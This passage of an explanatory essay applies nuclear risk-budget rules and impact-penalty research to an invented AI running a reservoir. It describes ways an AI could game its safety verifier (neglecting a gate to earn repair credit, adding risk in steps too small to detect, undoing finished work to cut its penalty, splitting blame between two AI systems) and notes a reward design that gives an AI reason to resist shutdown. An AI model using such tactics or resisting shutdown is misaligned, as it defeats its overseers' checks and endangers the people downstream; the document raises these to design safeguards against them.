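Adding up separate estimates can miss interactions between changes. A slightly higher water level and a slightly slower gate might each be harmless, but together they could let a flood over the dam. The NRC would ideally have a company's risk model include the effects of all past changes, and it asks for a record of any that the model doesn't yet include. The verifier at the reservoir could likewise simulate all the changes together and compare the result with the original baseline.

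The American proposal to let companies approve more of their own changes shows why the total matters. A plant with a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 could make about 100 changes that each added just under 5 in 10 million before it reached the cumulative limit of 1 in 10,000, which is double its original risk.

A budget can also cover temporary risks. Operating rules let American reactors run for short, limited periods while some safety equipment is out of service. If the risk of a flood were the same every day, an allowance of 10 in 1 million a year would let the reservoir stay at the high level for about 36 days a year. If the AI could forecast heatwaves early enough to fill the reservoir before they arrived, those days might prevent many of the blackouts that permanently high water would.

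### Can a past or promised reduction pay for a new risk?

The budget also depends on whether reductions in risk can offset increases. The table tracks five actions at the invented reservoir, with a budget of 10 in 1 million for dam failure. All figures are per million per year.

| Invented action | Change in dam risk | Total without credit | Total with credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the summer water level slightly | +3 | 3 | 3 |
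| Inspect the dam less often | +3 | 6 | 6 |
| Repair a worn gate | −5 | 6 | 1 |
| Raise the autumn water level slightly | +3 | 9 | 4 |
| Let heavier trucks cross the dam | +3 | 12 | 7 |

Without credit, the verifier would reject the heavier trucks. With credit, the repair makes room for them.

The main argument for credit is that it rewards repairs. If a reduction counted only when the operator submitted it together with an increase, the operator would have a reason to delay repairs until it wanted an increase. But if credit never expired, the operator could save it up. The larger spillway would cut the dam's risk at the present water level from 100 to 25 in 1 million. With full credit, the operator could later offset the entire reduction with increases, leaving the valley no safer than before the spillway. Credit that expires after a few years would still encourage repairs while preventing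 the operator from saving up large amounts.

The NRC judges the changes in a combined request together. A company may also list earlier changes that reduced risk, but it should say whether its risk model already includes them, to help avoid counting the same reduction twice. The guide sets no rate at which past reductions can offset new increases. A company that later modifies part of an approved combination has to consider whether the combination is still acceptable. Under the same rule, a reservoir operator who got permission for high water by building a spillway couldn't then quietly neglect the spillway.

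Promised reductions are harder to accept. Suppose the AI proposes raising the water now and promises that the spillway will be ready in five years. Raising the water would double the yearly chance of dam failure from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and the finished spillway would then cut it to 0.5 in 10,000. If the spillway has at least a two-thirds chance of being finished, the expected yearly risk after five years is no higher than today's. But the valley would face twice today's risk for the first five years either way, and the operator would have less reason to finish the spillway once the water was high. It seems safer to count a reduction only once it is in place.

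### Undoing one's own effects

Researchers have studied a closely related problem in work on impact penalties, which reduce an AI's reward according to how far it moves the world from the baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* discusses work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues on what they call offsetting, in which an AI undoes the effects of its own earlier actions. This differs from offsetting one risk against another, but both raise the question of when to give credit.

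One of their examples is an AI that gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the AI had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the AI can reduce the penalty for this departure by putting the vase back on the belt.

A specification that limits only harm wouldn't give the AI a reason to put the vase back on the belt, but it might allow it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so putting it back doesn't make breakage any more likely than it was there. Similarly, an AI that had repaired a reservoir gate could later undo the repair without exceeding the original risk.

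Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is off the belt, putting it back counts as a new harm. But under this baseline the AI also gets no credit for preventing damage that its own earlier action would cause. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The AI gets the full penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so it has no incentive to close it.

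*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* distinguishes these cases by what the AI undoes. Closing the door is desirable because the AI opened it only to go shopping, whereas putting the vase back on the belt is undesirable because saving the vase was the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggested allowing both kinds of offsetting but rewarding the AI in every state where the task is complete, so that it has a reason not to undo its work.

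The paper raises three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to stop the AI from undoing its work might also make it ignore the harmful side effects of leaving the work in place. Some tasks have no clear end, because the AI earns rewards for them continuously. And an AI that keeps earning rewards after finishing a task has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper concludes that the problem is still unsolved.

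If reductions earn credit, an AI can also gain credit by creating a risk and then removing it. Suppose the AI at the reservoir is responsible for maintenance and lets a gate rust until the risk of dam failure has risen by 10 in 1 million. It then repairs the gate and uses the claimed reduction of 10 in 1 million to justify a higher water level. If the baseline is an AI that is in charge but idle, the gate would have rusted anyway, so the repair counts as a reduction. If the baseline includes the engineers' normal maintenance, the neglect counts as an increase and the repair only cancels it.

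An AI could also create the risk in steps too small for an ensemble to detect, then remove all of it in one step large enough to detect. This works only if the verifier ignores increases it can't measure.

A simple rule would prevent most of this. Removing a risk that the AI created could cancel the penalty for creating it, but earn no further credit. The AI that closes the front door would have its penalty cancelled, while the AI that repairs the gate it neglected would gain nothing. A reduction in a risk that the AI didn't create could still offset an increase, but only if the verifier approved both as one plan, and only while the reduction lasted.

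The rule depends on knowing who created each risk. If two AI systems ran the dam, one could let the gate rust and the other could claim credit for the repair. The dam should therefore have a single risk budget that covers all the people and AI systems operating it.
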